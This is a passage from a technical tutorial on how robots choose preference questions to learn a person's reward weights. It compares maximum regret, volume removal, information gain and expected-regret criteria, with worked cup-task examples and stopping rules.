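Most of the computation goes into planning trajectories, which the robot does before the person sees the first question. If one trajectory takes 5 seconds to plan, 200 trajectories take about 17 minutes. Wilde's thesis calls this preparation a major obstacle to practical use because the robot has to repeat it for every new scene.

The rest takes little computation. With 200 hypotheses and four features, step 3 takes 200 × 200 × 4 = 160,000 multiplications, which a computer can do almost instantly. Regret doesn't depend on the person's answers, so the robot fills in the table once and updates only the probabilities after each answer.

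To compute information gain, the robot works out two posteriors for every candidate question, one for each trajectory the person might pick, and measures the uncertainty remaining in both. The maximum-regret score uses only the current posterior and the table, so the robot doesn't need to consider possible answers.

This difference in computation matters more when people can give more than two answers. In Wilde and colleagues' 2021 user studies, people moved a slider with 21 positions to show how strongly they preferred one trajectory. A robot that uses information gain has to sum over all 21 positions for every candidate question, but the maximum-regret score doesn't require this sum.

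In Wilde's measurements, choosing a question took about 0.3 seconds with maximum regret and about 6 seconds with information gain, on a single thread of a laptop processor. These times do not include planning the trajectories. The comparison also seems to favour maximum regret because, in the driving tests, the information-gain program searched 500,000 pairs of random trajectories and the maximum-regret program searched only 40,000. If the timings come from the same set-up, information gain took about 12 microseconds per pair and maximum regret about 7.5, so most of the twentyfold difference would come from the number of candidates rather than from the look-ahead.

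### Does each question reduce the worst case?

Wilde and colleagues describe their method as a greedy way to minimise the maximum error. They argue that the person must reject one of the two trajectories, so the robot can rule out one side of the worst disagreement it has found.

This is correct when answers are noiseless. P is the best trajectory for H, and Q is the best one for H′. If the person picks P, that rules out H′ and every other hypothesis for which Q is the best trajectory, except any under which P and Q score the same. In the cup example, the largest symmetric regret among the four hypotheses falls from 16 to 3.3 if the person picks T3, and to 0 if they pick T1.

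A robot with a finite list of trajectories will therefore finish. Each noiseless answer removes at least one trajectory, so three trajectories need at most two questions, and the mobile robot's 32 trajectories need at most 31. The same limit applies to any method that asks about the best trajectories of two remaining hypotheses, so it isn't an advantage of choosing the pair with the largest regret.

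The robot can also need as many questions as the limit allows. Suppose it can wait in any one of ten places, and each hypothesis gives 10 points to one place and nothing to the other nine. Every pair of hypotheses has a symmetric regret of 20, and each answer rules out only one place. The largest symmetric regret therefore stays at 20 through eight answers and falls to zero with the ninth. No other way of choosing which of these trajectories to compare would be faster.

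In other cases, a different question would reduce the worst case more. Here are four hypotheses and the best trajectory for each, with the rewards:

| Hypothesis | Reward of U1 | Reward of U2 | Reward of U3 | Reward of U4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| H2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| H3 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| H4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The largest symmetric regret is 20, between H1 and H2, so a robot that gives the hypotheses equal probabilities asks about U1 and U2. If the person picks U1, only H2 drops out. H1 and H4 remain, with a symmetric regret of 18. If the robot had asked about U3 and U4 instead, either answer would have eliminated two hypotheses, and the largest symmetric regret would have fallen to 2 after U3 or to 11 after U4.

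To find the better question, the robot would have to work out what would still be possible after each answer. Maximum-regret selection avoids this look-ahead, which Wang and Boutilier's 2003 method used.

When answers can be wrong, the worst-case loss never shrinks. A and D always keep some probability, so the robot could always lose 8 points by planning for the wrong one. Only the probability of such a loss falls. The winning score isn't a reliable measure of progress either. With 200 equally likely hypotheses, a pair's score is its symmetric regret divided by 40,000. If the answers later leave two hypotheses with a probability of one half each, that pair's score is its symmetric regret divided by 4, ten thousand times higher than at the start.

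Wilde's thesis states that the method has no theoretical guarantee of how efficiently it learns compared with the best possible sequence of questions. Wilde adds that such a guarantee would be especially useful here because it would apply directly to the quality of the robot's behaviour.

### Choosing which trajectories to plan

An earlier step, choosing the hypotheses for which the robot plans, has a guarantee. Uniform sampling often wastes planner runs because many different weights lead to the same or very similar trajectories. In *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) instead choose the weights one at a time. They find the hypothesis that the existing trajectories serve worst, plan for it, and add the resulting trajectory to the list.

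Finding that hypothesis exactly would again be difficult, so they calculate an upper limit on the regret with linear programming, which is standard and fast. The best achievable reward, plotted against the weights, is a curve that bends upwards. Between any two points where the robot has already planned, the curve therefore cannot rise above the straight line that joins them. The robot can already achieve the reward of the best trajectory on the list, so the person could lose at most the gap between that reward and the line.

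**Example**

In the cup task, the robot first plans for s = 0 and s = 1 and gets T3 and T1, each with a reward of 10. At s = 0.5, both trajectories score 5, while the straight line between the rewards at s = 0 and s = 1 is at 10, so the person could lose up to 5 points. The gap is largest there, so the robot next plans for s = 0.5 and finds T2, with a reward of 6.5.

The largest remaining gap is near s = 0.36, where T2 and T3 both score 6.36 and the straight line is at 7.45. After three runs of the planner, the robot knows that one of its three trajectories will be within 1.1 points of the best for any weights. (The true loss is zero, since there are no other trajectories, but the robot can't yet know this.)

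Botros and colleagues report that their method significantly outperformed uniformly spaced weights in several planning problems with different numbers of objectives. The guarantee assumes that the planner always finds the best trajectory, but in the 2020 driving tests the numerical solver sometimes returned poor solutions. The guarantee also applies only to the list of trajectories, so a robot with an excellent list may still need many questions to find out which trajectory the person wants.

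Wilde's thesis suggests two ways to reduce the preparation. The robot could plan for a few new hypotheses between questions, adding to its list as the conversation goes on. It could also keep the trajectory the person just picked and search only for a new one to compare it with. With 200 hypotheses, that means at most 199 candidates instead of 19,900 pairs. In the cup example, the robot would keep T3 after the first answer and compare it with T2, which is the same question the full search finds. The restricted search can't find a higher score than the full search, which also considers every pair that includes the preferred trajectory. Wilde left testing these ideas to future work and noted that how the robot chooses new hypotheses between questions could greatly affect the results.

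## When to stop asking and which trajectory to use

After the last answer, several reward hypotheses usually remain, but the robot can carry out only one trajectory. The choice of trajectory also affects when to stop, because most stopping rules estimate how much the person would lose if the robot used that trajectory now.

### Choosing the trajectory

The robot can plan for the mean weights, the average of all the hypotheses weighted by their posterior probabilities. Wilde and colleagues do this at the end of their 2020 algorithm. Or it can apply Savage's minimax-regret rule and take the trajectory with the smallest worst-case regret.

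**Example**

In the cup task, the four hypotheses start at 25% each. The robot assumes the person answers correctly 85% of the time and asks them to compare T1 and T3. This time the person picks T1, so A and B rise to 42.5% each, and C and D fall to 7.5% each. Expected regret is the average loss across the hypotheses, weighted by these probabilities.

| Trajectory | Worst-case loss | Expected regret before the question | Expected regret after the answer |
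|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 8 | 2.6 | **0.78** |
| T2 | **2.9** | **1.325** | 1.24 |
| T3 | 8 | 3.1 | 5.13 |

Before the question, the mean weights are (0.525, 0.475) and both rules choose T2. After the answer, the mean weights are (0.7175, 0.2825) and the planner switches to T1. The minimax rule still chooses T2, because D is still possible and a person who fits D would lose 8 points with T1.

### Why the mean weights minimise expected regret

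For linear rewards and regret measured as a reward difference, the proof takes two lines:

expected regret of T = sum over H of P(H) × (best reward under H − weights of H · features of T)

= (sum over H of P(H) × best reward under H) − mean weights · features of T

The first part of the second line is the same for every trajectory, so expected regret is lowest for the trajectory with the highest reward under the mean weights, which the planner returns. After the answer in the example, the first part is 7.955 and T1's reward under the mean weights is 7.175, so T1's expected regret is 0.78.

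The mean weights need not resemble anything the person might want. Before the first question, T2 is the best trajectory under only one hypothesis in four, so it is probably not the person's favourite, but it is never very bad. Planning for the most probable hypothesis can be much worse than planning with the mean weights. If A has a probability of 40% and C and D have 30% each, a robot that plans for A chooses T1, with an expected regret of 3.12. Using the mean weights, it chooses T2 and the expected regret falls to 1.71.

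The proof does not cover regret ratios. To minimise the expected ratio, the robot has to divide each hypothesis's weights by its best reward (or lowest cost) before averaging. The 2020 algorithm chooses questions by a ratio but returns the best trajectory for the plain mean of the weights, so that trajectory may not minimise the regret it uses to choose questions.

### Average loss or worst case

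The minimax rule makes sense when one bad outcome would be serious, but it ignores how probable each hypothesis is. Under the fixed-accuracy model, no hypothesis's probability ever reaches zero, so the robot would keep T2 even if the person picked T1 a hundred times. The rule also depends heavily on the most extreme hypotheses in the sample.

A robot can instead compare trajectories by the loss that each has a 95% chance of not exceeding. After the person picks T1 once, that loss is 8 for T1 and 2.9 for T2, so the robot keeps T2. If the robot repeats the question and the person picks T1 again, A and B together have 97% of the probability. The loss is then 0 for T1 and 2.1 for T2, so the robot switches to T1.

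### Stopping after a fixed number of questions

Most experiments ask a fixed number of questions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, from September 2026, still takes that number as an input. Fixing the number limits the person's effort but does not guarantee that the final trajectory is good.

A rough lower limit on the number of questions helps in deciding when to stop. Suppose 200 trajectories are equally likely to be the best. Identifying the best one takes 7.6 bits of information, which requires at least eight noiseless answers. If answers are 85% accurate, each carries at most 0.39 bits, so the robot needs about 20 answers to be nearly certain. It can stop earlier if many of the trajectories are almost equally good.

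Learning the weights themselves takes longer. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to the number of weights, multiplied by the logarithm of the required precision. Their participants each answered about 40 questions on the goals of heart transplant allocation. The number needed also depends on how the questions are chosen. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a model needed an estimated 958 random questions to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%, compared with 563 chosen by information gain and 413 chosen by a look-ahead method.

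### Stopping when the worst case is small enough

If answers are always correct, the robot can calculate the minimax regret over the remaining hypotheses and stop when it falls within a tolerance. *RIGA* (2023), a method that combines regret-based questions with a genetic algorithm, defines the tolerance as the largest acceptable gap to the best solution. With a tolerance of zero, the person gets their preferred solution. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) also allows the system to stop when further questions would be too burdensome.

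**Example**

The person picks T3 over T1, which leaves only C and D. T3 loses 0.4 points under C and nothing under D. With a tolerance of 0.5, the robot can stop after this one question and use T3.

The largest symmetric regret is still 3.3 at this point. The robot can also use this value to decide when to stop, since symmetric regret is the sum of the regrets in both directions and neither can exceed it, but the robot would often ask more questions than necessary.

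The guarantee that the person loses no more than the tolerance holds only if the true weights are among the hypotheses and every answer is correct. In the example, a person with weights (0.5, 0.5) is indifferent between T1 and T3 and might pick T3. They would then lose 1.5 points, not 0.4, because their weights aren't among the four hypotheses. A person who fits A and picks T3 by mistake would lose 8. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes minimax-regret methods as unsuitable for people who give inaccurate and inconsistent answers.

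Zilberstein and colleagues assume that a person picks the worse option only when the two differ by less than a fixed margin, and they keep every set of weights that fits the answers within that margin. Their fast method repeatedly cuts the set of possible weights. It can certify its precision only after it has run, and it has no advance limit on the number of questions, so they combine it with a method that has a proven limit on the expected number of questions, although the proof assumes noiseless answers.

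The tolerance also needs a meaningful scale. Wilson shows that changing the units of the features never turns a maximum regret of zero into a positive one, or the reverse. The effect of any other tolerance depends on the units.

Calculating minimax regret can delay the next question. Regan and Boutilier point out that a system that chooses its questions without using minimax regret could calculate it just once every few answers. A robot that already has a table of regrets avoids most of this delay.

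### Stopping when answers can be wrong

With noisy answers, the robot can use the posterior to set a limit on its expected regret or on the 95th percentile of its loss. The table continues the earlier run of questions, in which every answer fits C. The last column gives the information from the best available question, which matters for a rule below.

| Latest answer | Trajectory for mean weights | Expected regret | Loss at 95% | Best question (bits) |
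|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | T2 | 1.33 | 2.9 | 0.39 |
| T3 over T1 | T3 | 1.07 | 8 | 0.38 |
| T2 over T3 | T2 | 0.61 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| T2 over T1 | T2 | 0.47 | 2.9 | 0.20 |
| T2 over T3 | T2 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| T2 over T1 | T2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |

With a tolerance of 0.5, the expected-regret rule stops after three answers, while the 95% rule stops after five. After three answers, there is still a 14% chance that the person fits D and will lose 2.9 points.

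Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the 95% rule for robots that learn from demonstrations. They divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and a random one, so a person can set the tolerance as a percentage without knowing the scale of the rewards. They also account for the robot having only a sample of hypotheses. With 200 samples, it would use roughly the 195th smallest loss instead of the 190th, so it is unlikely to underestimate the true 95% value.

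In their simulations, this rule was more accurate than stopping when the learned policy had stayed the same for several demonstrations. A policy can stay the same just because the latest demonstrations were alike. Accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, but the robot stopped too early more often as that share grew, and its false positive rate passed 5% when about 20% were suboptimal. In a study with 11 people, the rule needed demonstrations in 22% of the states of a grid world, compared with 45% for the stable-policy rule. The participants' ratings of the result did not differ significantly. Comparisons carry less information than demonstrations, so these figures are of little help in estimating how many questions a robot would need.

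The 95% guarantee holds on average over people. If the starting probabilities match the population and the answer model is correct, at least 95% of the people for whom the robot stops will lose no more than the tolerance. The guarantee does not cover a particular person with unusual preferences.

Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, combine the average with the worst case. For each option, they find the rival with the highest expected advantage, counting only the hypotheses under which the rival is better. They recommend the option for which this advantage is smallest, and stop when it falls below a chosen percentage of its initial value. In the cup example, the value starts at 0.73, rises to 0.90 after the first answer, and falls to 0.08 after the fourth, when a robot with a 20% threshold would stop. Because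 the threshold is relative, the remaining loss may still be unacceptable if the initial value is very large.

### The discounted worst-case error

In their 2021 work on slider answers, Wilde and colleagues defined a worst-case error that takes the posterior into account:

discounted worst-case error = largest value over H of P(H) × (1 − performance of H)

Performance is either the alignment between H and the true weights or the relative reward, which is the true reward of the trajectory planned for H divided by the best possible reward. The error is large only if a hypothesis is both likely and bad.

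The robot can't use the worst-case error to decide when to stop asking, because the formula contains the true weights, which the robot doesn't know. Wilde and colleagues used this error to compare two kinds of answer, and proved that, for the same questions and noiseless answers, a slider never gives a larger worst-case error than a simple choice, because it rules out at least as many weights. The proof does not bound the loss itself.

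A robot could estimate the error by treating each hypothesis in turn as the truth, but a fixed stopping threshold would still be unreliable. With 200 equally likely hypotheses and relative rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most 0.005 before the first question, even though the robot has not yet learned anything about the reward.

### Stopping when information costs too much

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give each question a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer. The robot subtracts this penalty from the information it expects to gain from the question, and stops when the result is negative for every possible question. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the robot in the table above would stop after four answers.

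Stopping when no question is worth its cost has been proved optimal for total information minus total cost. On average, earlier answers can only reduce what a given later question adds, so if no single question is worth its cost now, a longer list of questions isn't either. The proof assumes that the answer model is correct and that the robot has found the best question. It also treats the later questions as fixed in advance, but a robot that adapts its questions might receive an answer that makes a later question more informative than any available now, so stopping could be premature.

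The designer still has to express the cost of a question in bits. For each of 100 simulated users, Bıyık and colleagues found the cost that would make the robot stop once alignment had changed by no more than 0.02 over three questions. They tested the average of these costs on 100 other simulated users, and the robot stopped close to the best point in all four tasks.

None of this limits regret. If only H2 and H3 remain in the first cup example, comparing *direct* with *wide* still yields 0.39 bits of information, although the answer cannot change what the robot does. Conversely, a hypothesis with a 2% probability and a possible loss of 100 points adds 2 points to the expected regret, but a question that isolates it yields only about 0.03 bits.

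### Checking the model before stopping

Any stopping rule that uses the posterior can end with high confidence in the wrong trajectory if the model is wrong. If the person cares about something that no feature measures, the posterior still narrows to the hypotheses that fit the answers best, and the calculated regret falls. Asking more questions doesn't solve this. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, learning levelled off when the reward model could not represent the true reward. The model of how the person answers can also be wrong. Merker and colleagues note that the usual one leaves out attention.

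The robot can test its model on questions it did not learn from. In their 2021 user studies, Wilde and colleagues set aside the answers to ten random questions and measured how well the learned posterior predicted them, which doesn't require knowing the true weights. A designer can run the same test before accepting a decision to stop. If the learned weights and an assumed accuracy of 0.85 are both right, the robot will predict five or fewer of ten answers correctly only about 1% of the time. A score that low is a reason to revise the features or the answer model, even if the calculated regret is zero.

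## Choosing between maximum regret, volume removal and information gain

A robot can change how it chooses questions without changing its hypotheses, answer model or stopping rule. The two main alternatives to maximum regret are older. Sadigh and colleagues introduced volume removal in 2017, and Bıyık and colleagues proposed information gain as its replacement in 2019. Both score a question by how much the answer would narrow down the reward weights, even if the weights it separates lead to the same trajectory.

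### Volume removal

When the person answers, the robot multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis. Before the robot rescales them, these products sum to less than 1. The missing part is the volume that the answer removes:

volume removed by an answer = 1 − average probability of that answer

The average runs over all hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. The robot can't know which answer it will get, so the version that Bıyık and Sadigh restate from the 2017 work assumes the less helpful one:

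score of a question = the smaller of the volumes removed by its two answers

Volume removal aims to learn the weights from few answers by choosing each question to cut away as much of the weight space as possible. It needs no planner. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes a continuous search that builds the two trajectories in each question from scratch. In the driving tasks, the search can also vary the starting positions and movements of the other cars.

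**Example**

Each of the four cup hypotheses has a probability of 25%, and the person answers according to the logistic model. When asked to choose between T1 and T3, the person picks T1 almost always under A, 98% of the time under B, 12% under C and almost never under D, for an average of 52.5%. The answer T1 therefore removes a volume of 0.475, and T3 removes 0.525. The volume removal score is the smaller number, 0.475. T1 against T2 scores 0.389, and T2 against T3 scores 0.344.

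Later papers average the two volumes, weighted by how likely each answer is. The score is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average probability that the person picks the first trajectory. For questions with two possible answers, both versions rank the questions in the same order and reach a maximum of 0.5 at p = 0.5.

### Why identical trajectories get the highest score

The score depends only on p, which can be 0.5 for two reasons. Half the hypotheses may confidently predict one answer and half the other, which makes an excellent question, or every hypothesis may give each answer a probability of 0.5. The second case occurs when the robot shows T1 twice, and the score is then 0.5, higher than any of the three real questions can reach.

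Whatever the person answers, the robot halves the probability of each hypothesis from 25% to 12.5% and counts half of the volume as removed. It then rescales the probabilities, which returns each hypothesis to 25%.

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of options. K identical trajectories reach the highest possible score, 1 − 1/K. They concluded that volume removal had worked in practice only because solvers usually missed the maximum and stopped at a lower peak, where the trajectories differed. A better solver could therefore make the questions worse. Choosing from a pool of random pairs helps somewhat, since exact duplicates are unlikely, but the pool can still contain pairs like the merging speeds of 24.9 and 25.1 mph.

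The defect also depends on the answer model. To speed up sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replaced the logistic function with a simpler one. It equals 1 when the hypothesis favours the trajectory the person picked, and otherwise falls exponentially with the reward difference. This function gives both answers to T1 against T1 a value of 1, so neither answer removes any volume and the question scores 0. T1 against T3 scores 0.47. The function isn't a proper answer model, because its values for the two answers don't sum to 1, but a designer who wants to keep volume removal could score questions with it.

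Another remedy is to let the person answer "About Equal". Bıyık and colleagues found that with this option, identical trajectories no longer have the highest possible score and volume removal learns better. But this would not be enough in the cup example. With their settings, the model predicts that a person who sees T1 twice answers "About Equal" 46% of the time. That question scores 0.64 out of a possible 0.67, while T1 against T3 scores only 0.56.

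### Information gain

Information gain measures uncertainty in bits. For something with two possible outcomes, of probability p and 1 − p, the uncertainty is

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Four equally likely hypotheses have an uncertainty of 2 bits. The value of a question is the expected reduction:

information gain = uncertainty about the weights now − expected uncertainty about the weights after the answer

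When the person compares T1 with T3, the remaining uncertainty is 1.26 bits if they pick T1 and 1.07 bits if they pick T3. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 1.17 bits, so the question's expected information gain is 0.83 bits.

The same number comes out of a second formula, because the answer carries as much information about the weights as the weights carry about the answer:

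information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty about the answer

The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights exactly, averaged over the hypotheses. It is high when the person finds the two trajectories about equally good. For example, a person who fits B gives T1 a reward of 7.0 and T2 a reward of 6.7, so they pick T1 only 57% of the time. Even if the robot knew this person's weights exactly, it would still have 0.98 bits of uncertainty about the answer, and asking can't remove that uncertainty.

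The second formula also takes less computation, since the robot doesn't have to calculate a posterior for each possible answer. It only needs the probability of each answer under each hypothesis.

### The first question about the cup

The table gives every question's scores, assuming equal starting probabilities and the logistic model. The maximum-regret scores are from the earlier example and don't depend on the answer model at this stage.

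| Question | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removal | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 and T3 | 1.00 | 0.17 | **0.83** | 0.475 | **1.00** |
| T2 and T3 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.344 | 0.21 |
| T1 and T2 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.389 | 0.28 |
| T1 and T1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | **0.500** | 0 |

Information gain and maximum regret both select T1 against T3, and both give the lowest possible score to a question that compares identical trajectories. Volume removal selects T1 against itself. Among the three questions that compare different trajectories, it also selects T1 against T3, but it has no equivalent of the column for the person's uncertainty.

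Now suppose the robot assumes a fixed accuracy of 0.85. T1 against T3 and T1 against T2 both have an information gain of 0.39 bits and a volume-removal score of 0.5. T2 against T3 has an information gain of 0.30 bits. Only maximum regret distinguishes between the first two, with scores of 1.00 for T1 against T3 and 0.28 for T1 against T2.

Under this model, however, both questions lead to the same posterior, because A and B favour T1 in each question and C and D favour the other trajectory. T1 against T3 is still the better choice, because a real person is more likely to make a mistake when the rewards are close, which the fixed-accuracy model leaves out. The rewards of T1 and T3 differ by at least 2 points under every hypothesis, while those of T1 and T2 differ by only 0.3 points for a person who fits B.

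### Where the criteria part ways

If the person picks T3 in the first question, all three criteria select T2 against T3 next, provided pairs of identical trajectories are excluded. If the person picks T1, the criteria disagree. Under the logistic model, the probabilities after that answer are 47.6% for A, 46.7% for B, 5.7% for C and almost zero for D.

| Second question | Information gain (bits) | Volume removal | Maximum regret |
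|---|---|---|---|
| T1 and T3 again | **0.23** | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| T1 and T2 | 0.17 | **0.30** | **0.12** |
| T2 and T3 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00003 |

Maximum regret selects T1 against T2 because A and C are the most likely pair of hypotheses with different trajectories. Volume removal selects the same question because the robot can hardly predict the answer. Information gain repeats the first question, T1 against T3, because most of the unpredictability in T1 against T2 comes from B, and a person who fits B is nearly indifferent between those two. A person who fits C would pick T3 over T1 88% of the time, so a second vote for T1 would almost rule out C.

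In this case the repeated question is also more useful for planning. If the person changes their mind and picks T3, the mean weights shift far enough for the planner to switch from T1 to T2. If the robot asks about T1 and T2 instead, the planner returns T1 whatever the person says, at least until the robot gets another answer. Maximum regret selects hypotheses for which acting on the wrong one would lose a lot of reward, but it does not take into account whether one answer is enough to change the plan.

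### Disagreement

Maximum regret has a close relative that measures the distance between weights and ignores reward. Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, wanted to simulate how future urban aircraft would land. No flight data existed, so they relied on the judgement of an expert. Volume removal didn't suit them because its search has no incentive to produce realistic flights. They chose two sets of weights instead, and showed the expert the landings that a planner returned for each:

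score = P(H) × P(H′) + μ × distance between the weights of H and H′

The coefficient μ sets the balance between how likely the two sets of weights are and how much they differ. When μ was low, the two sets were usually too similar to make a useful question. Performance improved as μ rose to about 500 and then levelled off.

The score adds its two parts, so the right μ depends on their scales. With the four cup hypotheses, the product of two probabilities can't exceed 0.25, so at μ = 500 the distance would determine every choice of question and the robot would ask about A and D every time. Katz and colleagues avoid this by drawing new weights from the posterior after each answer, so unlikely weights drop out of the sample. Maximum regret multiplies its parts, so it needs no such coefficient.

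Distance between weights is also a poor guide to differences in behaviour. The weights (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.3) are as far apart as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), but the planner returns T1 for both weights in the first pair, so the person would see the same motion twice. Katz and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the aircraft's possible accelerations so that small changes in the reward would still lead to different flights.

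One practical advantage of the criterion over maximum regret is that it needs fewer planner runs. The robot compares weights before it plans anything, so it runs the planner only twice per question. That is 80 runs over 40 questions, compared with 200 in the driving tests of maximum regret. Katz and colleagues needed less than 15 seconds per question on one processor.

With neural-network rewards, "disagreement" usually means training several networks and asking about the pair of trajectories that most divides their predictions. The score counts which trajectory each network prefers but not how strongly, so a near tie can score as high as a clear difference.

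### What each criterion needs

| | Maximum regret | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories it can show | the best one for each hypothesis | any | any |
| Planner runs before the first question | one per hypothesis | none | none |
| Uses the answer model for | the posterior | the posterior and the score | the posterior and the score |
| Considers both possible answers | no | yes | yes |
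| Depends on the scale of the rewards | yes | with the logistic model | with the logistic model |

A robot that uses volume removal or information gain can build its candidate questions from random actions, without a planner. Bıyık and colleagues did this in their 2019 simulations, with 500,000 questions. The robot still needs a planner at the end to turn the learned weights into a trajectory, but it runs the planner once instead of 200 times.

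Random actions tend to produce motions that nobody would want, so some designers generate the candidates with a planner. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) prepared 7,000 driving questions from 19 reward functions and 40 traffic scenes. Each trajectory was the best one for one of the reward functions, and the selection excluded functions that rewarded behaviour such as crashing. A robot can use information gain to choose from a pool like this one, which contains the same kind of question that maximum regret uses.

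**Answer model.** Information gain uses the answer model both to update the posterior and to score questions, so a wrong model does more damage than it does with maximum regret. The scale of the rewards matters too. For the person in the first table, comparing T2 with T3 gives 0.56 bits and comparing T1 with T2 gives 0.48. For someone who never makes a mistake, the order is reversed, with 0.81 bits for T2 and T3 and a full bit for T1 and T2. If the designer misjudges how careful people are, the robot may therefore rank its questions in the wrong order. The maximum-regret score uses the model only through the posterior, so before the first answer it is the same for a careful and a careless person.

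**Computing time.** Volume removal and information gain take about the same time to compute, because both need the probability of each answer under every sampled set of weights. With the 500,000 candidate questions and 1,000 weight vectors that Bıyık and Sadigh used, the robot computes 500 million probabilities to choose each question. Asking one question at a time is also slow because the robot has to sample the weights again after each answer, according to *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024).

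Generating several questions at once reduces the waiting, but the ten highest-scoring questions are often nearly identical. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore start with the 200 highest-scoring questions and repeatedly find the two most alike and drop the one with the lower score, until ten are left. Bıyık and colleagues note that such methods also work with information gain.

Maximum regret requires advance planning, which suits a robot that can prepare overnight for a known scene. A robot that enters an unfamiliar kitchen and must ask its first question within a minute would do better with random candidates.

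**Guarantees.** Only volume removal has a guarantee for choosing one question at a time. The 2019 paper also claimed one for information gain, but Bıyık and colleagues withdrew the claim in 2020 because the proof requires a property that information gain lacks when each question depends on earlier answers. The guarantee for volume removal measures progress by the probability removed before rescaling, so a question that compares identical trajectories scores very well even though the answer teaches the robot nothing.

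### Learning the weights or the best trajectory

A robot that uses information gain may ask about trajectories it would never carry out. Suppose the cup task also allows a slow trajectory, S, with a speed of 3 and no clearance. S is worse than T1 for any weights, so no planner would return it and maximum regret would never select it.

**Example**

The person has picked T1 over T3, so A and B are the main candidates. Asking about S against T3 now has an expected information gain of 0.29 bits, more than any other question. A person who fits A picks S 85% of the time, because even a little speed matters more to them than clearance, while a person who fits B picks it only 29% of the time.

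The answer separates A from B, which is useless in this task because the arm will carry out T1 for either one. It becomes useful if the designer later limits the arm's speed to 9, because A and B then call for different trajectories. A robot that can't tell A from B may then use T2 for a person who fits A, and that person would lose 1.2 points.

The same reasoning applies on a larger scale when a robot uses the learned reward in new rooms, with new obstacles or for different objects. The designer can't foresee which differences between weights will matter, so it makes sense to reduce the uncertainty about all of them. Choosing questions by maximum regret reduces this uncertainty only for differences that change the best trajectory in the scenes the designer has prepared. Bıyık and colleagues' software library for learning rewards includes regret as an additional benchmark.

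Information gain, however, does not measure how much the person would lose if the robot learned the wrong reward. One bit about the weight on a trivial feature counts as much as one bit about whether the arm may pass close to someone's face, so a robot with a limited number of questions may use several of them on differences that hardly matter to the person.

### Conditions that favour each criterion

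Maximum regret is the natural choice when the robot has to do one task, or a few known ones, and a planner can reliably find the best trajectory. It is especially suitable when some mistakes are much worse than others. A question that isolates an unlikely hypothesis with a very large possible loss yields almost no information, but it can still have one of the highest regret scores. The designer should choose the units of the features first, because changing them can change which question scores highest. It also helps if the trajectories differ enough for people to tell which one they prefer, because the score ignores how hard a question is to answer.

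Information gain is a better choice when the robot will reuse the reward in situations that the designer can't list in advance, or when planning for hundreds of hypotheses would take too long. It requires a reasonable estimate of how consistently people answer. Bıyık and colleagues proved their stopping rule for this criterion, which is to stop when no question is informative enough to justify asking it. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* describes information gain as the state of the art for rewards with few parameters, and extends it to neural networks by sampling them from a much smaller space of parameters. Maximum regret would be hard to extend in the same way, because the robot would have to find the best behaviour for every sampled network.

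Volume removal is now useful in fewer cases. One is when people answer every question with the same accuracy and no two trajectories in the pool are alike. The person's uncertainty is then the same for every question, so volume removal and information gain rank the questions identically, and volume removal is easier to calculate. This might apply to a small, hand-picked set of clearly different motions. Volume removal may also be worth keeping in an existing system that builds its questions by continuous search, provided the designer sets a minimum difference between the two trajectories. In other cases, information gain takes no more computation, and it learned faster in the tests that compared the two.

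## Selecting by expected regret and by change in behaviour

A robot can ask the question whose answer it expects to lower the regret of its final trajectory the most. This accounts for whether an answer would change the robot's plan, which maximum regret leaves out, and for how much reward depends on the answer, which information gain leaves out.

### Looking ahead to the final trajectory

The robot scores each candidate question in four steps:

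1. Assume that the person gives the first answer, and update the posterior.
2. Find the trajectory the robot would then use, which is the best one for the mean weights, and calculate its expected regret.
3. Do the same for the second answer.
4. Average the two regrets, weighted by the probability of each answer.

It then asks the question with the lowest average.

**Example**

Before the first question in the cup task, the robot would use T2, with an expected regret of 1.325. Suppose answers are 85% accurate and the robot considers asking the person to compare T1 and T3. If the person picks T1, the robot switches to T1 and its expected regret is 0.78. If the person picks T3, the robot switches to T3 and its expected regret is 1.07. Both answers are equally likely, so the average expected regret after the question is 0.925.

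| Question | Expected regret afterwards, accuracy 0.85 | Expected regret afterwards, logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| T1 and T3 | **0.925** | **0.18** |
| T1 and T2 | **0.925** | 0.80 |
| T2 and T3 | 1.08 | 0.53 |

At a fixed accuracy, the questions T1 against T2 and T1 against T3 tie because both lead to the same posterior, but the logistic model breaks the tie.

### The value of an answer

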